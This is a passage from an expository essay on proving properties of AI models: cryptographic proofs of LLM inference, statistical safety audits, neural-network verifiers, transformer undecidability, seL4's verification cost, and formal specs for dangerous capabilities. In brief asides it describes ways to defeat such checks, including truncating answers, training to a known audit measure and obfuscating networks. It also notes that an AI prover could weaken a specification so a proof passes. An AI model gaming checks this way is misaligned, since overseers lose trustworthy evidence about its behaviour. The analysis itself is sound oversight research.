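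Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens of context and assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. Anthropic proved in Lean that the protocol is secure, but the fast code that people would run has no such proof.

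*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A whole answer can be proved with one pass through the model, because the finished answer can be fed in together with the prompt. The proof then shows that each token of the answer is the one the model would have chosen given the tokens before it.

Sable also proves that the answer ended where it should have. Without this check, a developer could cut off an answer just before the forbidden part. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts shortened answers as valid and by default checks only one output token per proof. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard.

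Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so the system suits open models. The verifier also has to see the complete input, including any system prompt. Otherwise the proof would be about a different input from the one the verifier saw.

### What a rounded copy leaves open

All three recent systems use whole numbers, as the proofs of training for neural networks do, so their proofs apply to a rounded copy of the model. *zkLLMPoT* argues that its rounding is much finer than the changes of around 0.3 in average loss that it is meant to detect. This is reassuring for average loss but less so for individual answers.

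Measurements on the complete systems suggest that the integer copy often picks a different token. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. At that rate, if the differences were independent, only about one in twenty answers of 20 tokens would be identical. For FlashProve, the two versions differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Average ability falls much less. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

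A proof that the integer copy gave no forbidden answer therefore doesn't show that the original model would give none on the same prompts. The developer can avoid this problem by serving the integer version to customers too, as Sable requires.

### A thousand prompts without a forbidden answer

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts to a committed model and the grader finds no forbidden answer. If the developer supplies a complete proof for every answer, the auditor has proof of 1,000 facts, each about one prompt under particular settings. These facts don't logically imply anything about other prompts.

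If the auditor drew the prompts at random from a stated distribution, such as last month's customer requests, the test also supports a statistical claim. Let *q* be the share of prompts in that distribution that lead to a forbidden answer. The probability that all 1,000 prompts pass is (1 − *q*)^1000, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that distribution is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a million such requests a day could still give about 3,000 forbidden answers daily.

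The statistical step is much weaker than the cryptography. *zkLLMPoT* puts the chance of a false proof at about 2^−127, but a model with a failure rate of 0.3% passes the test one time in twenty. If a developer could submit twenty such models, on average one would pass.

The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to prompts that an adversary chooses. If one prompt in a billion produces forbidden answers, the model has a 99.9999% chance of passing the test, but an attacker who knows that prompt can use it every time. An auditor can include known attacks in the test, but the result then covers only those attacks. When decoding is random, an attacker can also retry the same prompt. If a prompt produces a forbidden answer 1% of the time, a test that runs it once will probably miss the problem, while an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of success.

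If the proving time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, 1,000 proofs on a single machine would take roughly this long:

| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Time per proof | 1,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | One output token | 2,781 s | 32 days |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 4.5 days |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Selected operators, 512 tokens | 131 s | 36 hours |
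| Sable | 32 billion | A complete sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 26 hours |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens, with one output token checked | 9 s | 2.6 hours |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. Different prompts can be proven in parallel on separate GPUs, and proving them in batches saves some work: Sable proved four sequences together in 253 seconds instead of 370. Shortening a prompt may not reduce proving time proportionally. In tests on GPT-2 models, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that cutting the context from 32 tokens to 4 reduced proving time by less than half.

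Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 1,000 prompts would cost $64. Lowering the limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts. At the same price per proof, this would cost $192,000 and take one GPU almost nine years.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster statistical audit, in which the developer commits to all intermediate values and reveals only those on sampled paths through the network. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds. However, the developer also has to reveal the weights on those paths.

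### Who writes the grader

For a multiple-choice test, the grader compares the model's choice with the correct one. For programming tasks, it can run the code against tests. No such program exists for deciding whether an answer is harmful, so the specification problem recurs. A list of forbidden phrases is exact but misses paraphrases. A trained classifier catches some paraphrases, but, as with training data, the proof covers only the classifier's labels. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

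In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses the measure. The safety check uses either the loss on a set of refusals or toxic texts, or a score based on the model's next-token predictions. Neither requires the model to write an answer, so a model could assign high probability to the opening words of a refusal and still go on to give the forbidden instructions. The developer also learns the measure before committing to the weights, and so can train the model to score well on it. The paper warns against reading its certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

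A model that refuses every request would also pass a test for forbidden answers. The auditor therefore has to include ordinary requests and grade whether the answers are useful, and a useful answer is no easier to specify than a forbidden one.

If the proofs leave the answers visible, people can grade them afterwards, and nobody has to write the standard as a program. But reviewers may disagree, and reading millions of answers is slow. It is more practical to have reviewers measure how often an automatic grader is wrong. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, finding no flags in 1,000 answers supports an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of the 0.3% for a grader that misses none. This correction holds only if the grader has the same error rate on the tested model's answers as on the reviewers' sample.

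Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish what a user intends from the program meant to carry it out. A valid proof doesn't show that the program does what the user intended. For example, a grader that checks one answer at a time might pass ten harmless-looking answers that together explain how to make a weapon.

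## Proving how a network behaves on every input in a range

For some small networks, software can prove a statement about every input within given limits at once, which proofs about individual prompts cannot do. Well-known examples are the networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

The prototype has 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes in five numbers describing the motion of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

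In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. One is that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. To state this exactly, engineers set a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs, which together define a box. The claim is that at every point in the box, the score for "clear of conflict" is lower than the other four scores. People choose the distance that counts as "far enough", and the proof doesn't check that choice.

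### Why the problem is hard

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. If it were known whether each neuron's sum was positive, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the standard simplex algorithm could check whether any input in the range violates the required behavior. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of positive and negative sums, or about 2 × 10^90.

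Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. Such an algorithm could also be used to quickly solve many other hard problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true.

Turning a formula into a network shows the connection. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*" becomes a neuron that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*). For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons for each variable *x* compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which is 0 only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1. The formula can be true if and only if some input makes all these results 0. A verifier that is fast on every ReLU network could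 therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm by letting neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule while it searches for a counterexample. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and considers a neuron's positive and negative cases separately only when it has to. Katz and colleagues found they could ignore many of the neurons, which let them verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

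### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Many newer verifiers calculate bounds on each neuron's output. A network adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues has one input *x*, two neurons, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1.

1. Both *x* and −*x* are between −1 and 1.
2. After ReLU, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each between 0 and 1.
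3. Their sum *y* is therefore between 0 and 2.

The upper limit of 2 is correct but doesn't prove the claim. It assumes that both neurons output 1 at the same time, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. Splitting the problem into two cases removes this impossible combination. If *x* is at least 0, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* is again at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1.

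Each further split can double the number of cases, so verifiers try to get tight bounds without splitting. For *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. This gives *h*₁ ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (−*x* + 1)/2. When the verifier adds the two, *x* cancels out and *y* ≤ 1 follows without a split. Straight lines give a tighter bound than intervals here because they preserve both neurons' dependence on the same *x*.

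For larger networks, a verifier first computes bounds of this kind and splits only the cases where the bounds are too loose. A neuron whose sum can't change sign within the permitted range needs no split. This is why a claim about tiny changes to one image can be provable even when the network has millions of neurons.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on a GPU. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

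The ACAS Xu networks have become an easy test for verification tools. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. The property was false in 47 of the problems.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

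| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proven | Disproven | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories are right throughout a box of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | A safety certificate holds in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | Rewording doesn't change the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
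| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 (photos) | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of inputs is a better guide to the difficulty of a proof than the number of parameters. ACAS Xu and Cersyve have at most six inputs, so a verifier can cut a large range into small boxes and check each one. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photo gives 2^3072. Proofs about image networks therefore cover only images very close to one given picture. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change.

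The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, but attention involves functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark is also harder because it excludes problems that a simple method could already solve. The networks use a simpler version of one of the usual transformer components, and they label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to reduce their accuracy. In one benchmark of image classifiers trained for provable robustness, one classifier labelled 83.5% of unchanged test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct for 66.0% of the images when each colour value (on a scale of 0 to 255) could change by up to 2. For a classifier trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were only 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for networks trained this way, up to 14% of the test images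 remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A developer who wanted to avoid inspection could presumably do the same, so a rule that requires proofs of a network's behavior should make the developer responsible for producing them.

### A proof about sentences

The safeNLP benchmark is the most relevant to concerns about chatbots. One of its two networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. Another model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. Reworded versions of the sentence are converted in the same way, and the smallest box containing all the results is the range to be checked. The verifier must prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

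Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but which sentences they correspond to is hard to say. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample found inside it may not match any real sentence. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the much larger model that produces the 30 numbers. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems, but this screening wouldn't prove anything about how the larger system responds to the inputs that pass.

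### What a verdict of "proven" rests on

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. The competition doesn't require a checkable proof when a verifier reports that a property holds, and the result counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT's results may be correct, but on the CIFAR-100 networks it proved just 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The transformer benchmark also excludes problems for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed.

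Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a property holds based on sampled outputs, a method its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 verified properties. Ladner and colleagues want to require checkable proofs in the long term. Until then, the verifier's code is part of the trusted computing base.

Rounding is a problem here too, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the networks run in floating point. Under earlier rules, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it that only worked within a numerical tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, counterexamples are checked with one fixed version of the software, which makes the results repeatable. However, a property proven over the real numbers still may not hold when the same network runs on a different chip.

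### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Another approach is to work out how a network solves its task and use that explanation in the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then set out to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

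Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Each one is a program that calculates a number from the model's weights, together with a mathematical proof that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. They measured the length of the whole proof by the FLOPs needed to run the program:

| Strategy | FLOPs | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (1.4 × 10^14) | 99.92% |
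| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Same, but ignoring a dependence between two terms | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Same, with a cruder approximation of a minor part of the model | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its proven accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs reduce the proven accuracy much more. The last result in the table is correct but useless.

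These savings depend on knowing how the models work. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 230,000 times as much attention as 40. The order of the numbers and a direct path that bypasses the attention head hardly matter.

The second strategy uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, the model's scores for the input 12, 50, 31, 20 are a mixture of its scores for simpler inputs, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. If 50 has the highest score in all the relevant simpler inputs, it must also have the highest score in the mixture. A proof therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other value at a time. That gives at most 64^3, or 262,144, combinations, each with a few variants. For inputs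 of ten numbers, the number of combinations would stay the same, but testing every input would take about 10^18 runs.

The third strategy also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being read. The full table of attention scores has 64 × 64 entries, one for each pair of numbers, but a list of 64 values describes it almost perfectly. The program can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst case for it. Without the explanation, grouping these inputs would be unjustified, and the program would have to check them separately.

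The accuracy of the explanation also affects the result. Among proofs of the same length, the proven accuracy tended to be higher for models whose attention scores fitted the simple list more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network. It lists two later papers that use the method, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues.

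The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which matches a simple pattern except for small errors. In the actual models, these errors mostly don't build up. But a proof that doesn't include the reason must allow for them combining in the worst possible way, just as the interval bound for the two-neuron network allowed for *x* being 1 and −1 at once. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

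They expect the problem to affect larger networks too, and suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case proofs. Their models also lack the feed-forward layers that hold most of the weights in models such as Llama 3.1 405B. The FLOP counts leave out the work of finding the explanation, which people did by hand.

### Where transformers become undecidable

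Checking every possible input would in principle settle any question about a language model with a fixed context length and fixed numerical precision. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 512 tokens allow 50,000^512 inputs, or about 10^2406, which is too many to check.

A proof can cover a huge number of inputs without checking each one. In the vision transformer benchmark, each of 3,072 colour values can go up or down by 1 or stay the same, which allows up to 3^3072, or about 10^1466, versions of one image. α,β-CROWN proved 123 such properties with a limit of 100 seconds each. But the versions of an image are nearly identical, while 512 tokens can form entirely different texts. None of the published proof techniques described here covers every text that a large language model can take as input.

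Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied how hard such questions are in general. They consider transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it, and ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. A safety question takes this form if "accept" stands for the forbidden behaviour. The answer depends on the limits placed on the transformer:

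| Length of the text | Numerical precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Grows slowly with the length | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Fixed | Decidable, but extremely hard in the worst case |
| Limited | Any | Decidable; NP-complete or harder |

The proof of undecidability uses a tiling puzzle, which specifies a finite set of tile types, rules for which tiles may be neighbours, a first tile and a last tile. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether a valid tiling of some size exists. Sälzer and colleagues showed how to turn any puzzle into a four-layer transformer that reads a text as rows of tiles. Its attention heads look up each tile's neighbours, and it accepts the text only if every rule is satisfied. The transformer therefore accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every transformer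 whether it accepts some text, because that algorithm could also decide whether every puzzle has a solution.

Every run of this transformer finishes, unlike in the halting problem, but there are infinitely many texts to check. Fixed precision removes this difficulty, because a transformer with a limited number of bits can't distinguish all long texts. If it accepts a very long text, one can cut out pieces without changing the result until the length is at most exponential in the size of the transformer. It is therefore enough to check the finitely many texts up to that length.

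A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. For fixed precision, Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is at least as hard as any in the class NEXPTIME. Mathematicians have proven that no algorithm can solve a problem this hard quickly in every case, whereas they have not ruled out a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems.

The undecidability and hardness results assume "hardmax" attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Real language models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the same results hold for softmax.

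External memory can bring back undecidability even if the context length and precision are fixed. Suppose a model can read and write a file of unlimited size, a small piece at a time, for an unlimited number of rounds. It could then carry out any program step by step, with the current instruction in its context and the data in the file. An algorithm that could decide, for every such model, whether it ever writes a forbidden string would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Limiting the file size makes the question decidable again, because the system then has finitely many states, but the number of possible contents of a one-gigabyte file alone has about 2.4 billion digits.

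Questions about what a network does on all inputs can therefore be undecidable, decidable but infeasible, or feasible:

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Undecidable | Does a given transformer with hardmax attention and unlimited precision accept any text of any length? |
| Decidable but infeasible | Does any 512-token prompt make a given large language model output a certain string? |
| Feasible | Does a given ACAS Xu network always report "clear of conflict" within a certain box of inputs? |

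Better methods can make a decidable question practical to answer. Before 2017, the ACAS Xu networks were too large for any verifier, but now a proof often takes seconds. No algorithm can answer an undecidable question for every transformer, though proofs about individual transformers are still possible.

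## What a complete specification cost for the seL4 kernel

Each proof about the ACAS Xu networks covers a single property, but a proof can cover a program's entire behaviour if somebody first writes a complete specification of it. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel from the Australian research centre NICTA. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which handles only basic tasks, such as separating programs from each other and passing messages between them, and leaves the rest to ordinary software.

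In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code always follows such a specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, it answers every request in finite time, and no malformed request can subvert it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can check this for every possible kernel, so the team worked out the proof by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checked every step.

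### Two kernel operations in plain words and in logic

The top-level specification describes what the kernel does and leaves out how. Slides from NICTA (2014) show the definition of "suspend", which stops a thread (a sequence of instructions that the kernel can run or pause). In plain words, the kernel cancels any message exchange the thread is waiting on and then marks the thread as inactive. If *s* is the kernel's state before the operation, *s*′ its state afterwards and *t* the thread, this becomes:

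*s*′ = setState(*t*, Inactive, cancelMessage(*t*, *s*))

Further definitions state exactly what setState and cancelMessage change.

The rule for scheduling, which decides what runs next, is looser. The kernel may switch to any thread that is ready to run, or to the idle thread, which does nothing. Leaving aside the rest of the state, a change from *s* to *s*′ is allowed if and only if:

current(*s*′) = idle, or there is a thread *t* with ready(*t*, *s*) and current(*s*′) = *t*

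### Refinement

A second, executable specification sits between this abstract specification and the C code, and defines the algorithms and data structures. For scheduling, it keeps a queue of threads for each priority level and picks the first ready thread from the highest level that has one. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. Refinement means that every step the more detailed version can take matches a step that the more abstract version allows. To prove it, one defines a relation *R* that pairs each detailed state *s* with the abstract states σ it can represent, and then shows for every operation:

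If *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the detailed version can go from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract version can go from σ to some σ′ for which *R*(σ′, *s*′) holds.

If the two versions start in matching states, then by induction every run of the C code, however long, matches a run the specification permits. For example, if threads 1 and 2 are ready and thread 3 is suspended, the abstract rule allows thread 1, thread 2 or the idle thread to run next, so code that picks thread 1 passes. If a bug left thread 3 in a queue and the scheduler ran it, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail at that point. User programs in the proof can change anything they have access to, in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as ordinary ones.

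Refinement guarantees only what the specification requires. A kernel that always ran the idle thread would be useless but would still satisfy the abstract scheduling rule, though the executable specification rules it out. Refinement can also fail to preserve secrecy. If the specification allows either thread 1 or thread 2 to run next, code that chooses between them according to a secret bit follows the specification but leaks the bit. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed such choices from the specification before proving that seL4 can keep one program's secrets from another. This change took 18.5 person-months, including repairs to the existing proofs.

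### Lines and person-years

The line counts below are from 2009. The effort figures are the project's own estimates.

| Part | Lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 | 2 |
| C code | 8,700 | 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 0.3 |
| Executable specification, translated from the prototype | 13,000 | 0.2 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 110,000 | 8 |
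| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 55,000 | 3 |
| Proof tools and libraries | – | 9 |

The total for seL4 was 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team could do the same for a new kernel in 8 person-years, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for a kernel of this size without any proof. By 2014, further proofs about security and the compiled code had brought the proofs and specifications to 480,000 lines.

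Writing the abstract specification took four person-months, while the two refinement proofs took 11 person-years, about 33 times as much work. Getting the specification right took more than those four months, because the first refinement proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the design or algorithms. The second proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, compared with 16 that people had found earlier by using the kernel and porting it to another processor.

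About 80% of the effort in the first proof went into invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation must preserve. For example, if a program holds the right to reply to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Because an invariant has to hold across the whole kernel, a small change to the code can require a lot of new proof. When the team added single-use reply rights, less than 5% of the code changed, but redoing the proofs took about a person-year. An approval process based on full specifications would require this kind of rework for every software update that changes how the parts interact.

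### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumes the correctness of the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the routines that manage the processor's caches and address translation. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C.

The team later removed the compiler from this list through translation validation, in which a tool compares each compiled function with the C code. The tool uses a model of the ARM processor that other researchers had tested extensively against real chips. In 2014, the tool succeeded for every C function in the original proof at a modest level of compiler optimisation, but the kernel typically ran 15% to 25% slower than at the usual level. At the usual level, the tool succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that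 users no longer need to trust the compiler on supported processors with the right settings. The assembly code, boot code and cache management still rely on manual review. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multicore version and protection against timing leaks as work in progress.

### Why a kernel can have a complete specification

seL4 has a small, fixed interface. Programs can make six kinds of system call, and five of these require a capability, a token that gives the program the right to use a particular object. The calls do different things for different kinds of object, so the full interface is larger than six operations, but it is still a finite list. All quantities are machine words of fixed size, and the top level of the kernel's global state consists of five arrays, two integers and four pointers.

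The seL4 designers decided what counted as correct, so if the code and the specification disagreed, they could change either one. They made 54 changes to the C code solely to simplify the proof. They avoided features of C that are hard to reason about and let the kernel check for interrupts only at a few chosen points. They also moved difficult decisions, such as how to divide up memory, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. The team then had to prove only that the kernel carries out those decisions correctly, not that the decisions are sensible.

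Like the seL4 kernel, a language model with a limited context has a finite interface, but nobody has decided which answers are correct for each prompt. The kernel's designers could also restructure the code whenever a proof became too difficult, which developers can't do with trained weights.

### When the specification or the model was wrong

Klein and colleagues accept the objection that such a proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the specification is much shorter than the code and easier to reason about. Still, the 2014 paper records three cases in which the specification or the assumptions behind it fell short:

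- **A crash.** When the team first compiled seL4 with CompCert, the verified C compiler, the kernel crashed. The instructions for linking the program's parts relied on habits of the usual compiler that the C standard doesn't guarantee. Neither the kernel's proof nor the compiler's covered linking.
- **Impossible interrupts.** On one development board, the kernel frequently received interrupts that it had switched off. The formal hardware model rules this out, so anyone relying on the model would have deleted the code that handles such interrupts.
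- **Leaks.** When the team tried to prove that seL4 can isolate programs from each other, it found many channels through which information could pass, for example when the kernel deletes objects or delivers interrupts. Some of them surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years.

The leaks are the clearest example of an incomplete specification, because the code had followed it. Klein and colleagues don't count them as defects in the code. They changed the scheduler to close one channel and stated how users must configure the system to avoid the others. The finished secrecy proof still doesn't cover leaks through the processor's caches. The team found all three problems itself, and none of the accounts mentions harm to users.

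These security proofs also show how much effort it can take to check that a specification says what people meant. They took 4.1 person-years, about twelve times as long as writing the abstract specification, and covered only some of the properties that users might want. The seL4 project warns that users may have expectations that the proven properties don't capture.

### AI provers in 2025 and 2026

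Language models have become much better at writing proofs of this kind. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes proof steps, and conventional tools repair rejected steps and finish simple parts. By the paper's own measurements, the system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, substantially more than earlier language-model methods or Sledgehammer, Isabelle's established automatic prover.

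The 77.6% result is a share of theorems proven, so it doesn't show how much of the work on seL4 AI could have done. The remaining theorems may well be the hardest and account for a much larger share of the effort than their number suggests. The benchmark also supplies the statements to be proven, whereas the original team had to work out which invariants it needed.

*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, claims more broadly that AI agents can write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs, in F* and in proof assistants such as Lean and Coq. It dates this ability to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available. That output is comparable in length to the whole seL4 proof. However, the claim is the developers' own assessment, and line counts are weak evidence of how often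 an agent succeeds at a given task.

If AI had done all the proving for seL4 and nobody had needed to build new proof tools, the human work would have fallen from 22.7 person-years to the 2.7 spent on the design, the code and the two specifications. But the team found many of the mistakes in its specification through failed proof attempts. An AI allowed to edit the specification can complete a difficult proof by weakening the requirement, and the proof checker will accept the result. People would therefore have to review every change to the specification, even if they never read the proofs.

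A 2024 outline of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan suggested that within two years, an AI tool might produce verified software from a specification in an afternoon. Progress in proof writing makes this more plausible for programs with clear requirements, but the forecast assumes that the specification already exists. A commenter with experience in cryptography objected that cryptographers needed decades to define much simpler concepts precisely.

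The British research agency ARIA has changed its plans in response to these developments. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks mathematical safety guarantees. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before. ARIA also moved £18 million intended for training specialised models into tools for writing and checking proofs, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

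Ammann cites as a precedent HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In its tests, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann expects AI to make such proofs easier to produce. As it does, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will still have to understand and check. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It is also funding research on how the people affected by a system can help decide what its specification should require, since a specification can include a choice about how much risk is acceptable.

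## Whether the absence of a dangerous capability can be proven

The designers of seL4 could write a complete specification because they decided what counted as correct. Rules about dangerous capabilities are harder to specify because they concern what people could do with a model. For example, a single demonstration would disprove the claim "no user can get help from this model in making a biological weapon", but proving it requires an exact definition of help and an argument that covers every user.

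### Attempts to write the claim formally

The simplest version refers only to the model's answers. Let *M*(*p*, *r*) be the answer to prompt *p* with random seed *r*, and let Forbidden be a program that returns 1 if an answer helps with a biological weapon and 0 if it doesn't. The claim is then:

For all *p* and *r*: Forbidden(*M*(*p*, *r*)) = 0

If prompts and answers have a maximum length, this is decidable, although checking every prompt would take far too long. The bigger problem, as with graders for fixed tests, is that nobody knows how to write the program Forbidden. The same instructions for growing a virus can help a vaccine developer or an attacker. Advice on repairing an incubator is harmless when given to nearly anyone, but it might be the only help an attacker still needs.

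Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguish specifications about a system's outputs from specifications about outcomes. A specification about outcomes needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. For the weapon claim, it could compare what a person achieves with and without the AI model. If *W* means that person *u* has a working weapon within two years, the claim becomes:

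For every person *u*: P(*W* if *u* has *M*) − P(*W* if *u* doesn't have *M*) ≤ ε

The comparison is necessary because some experts could build the weapon without the model's help. The limit ε can't realistically be zero, since even a model that only translates foreign articles might help someone a little. If 1,000 people try to build a weapon and ε is 0.1%, the specification allows up to one additional weapon on average.

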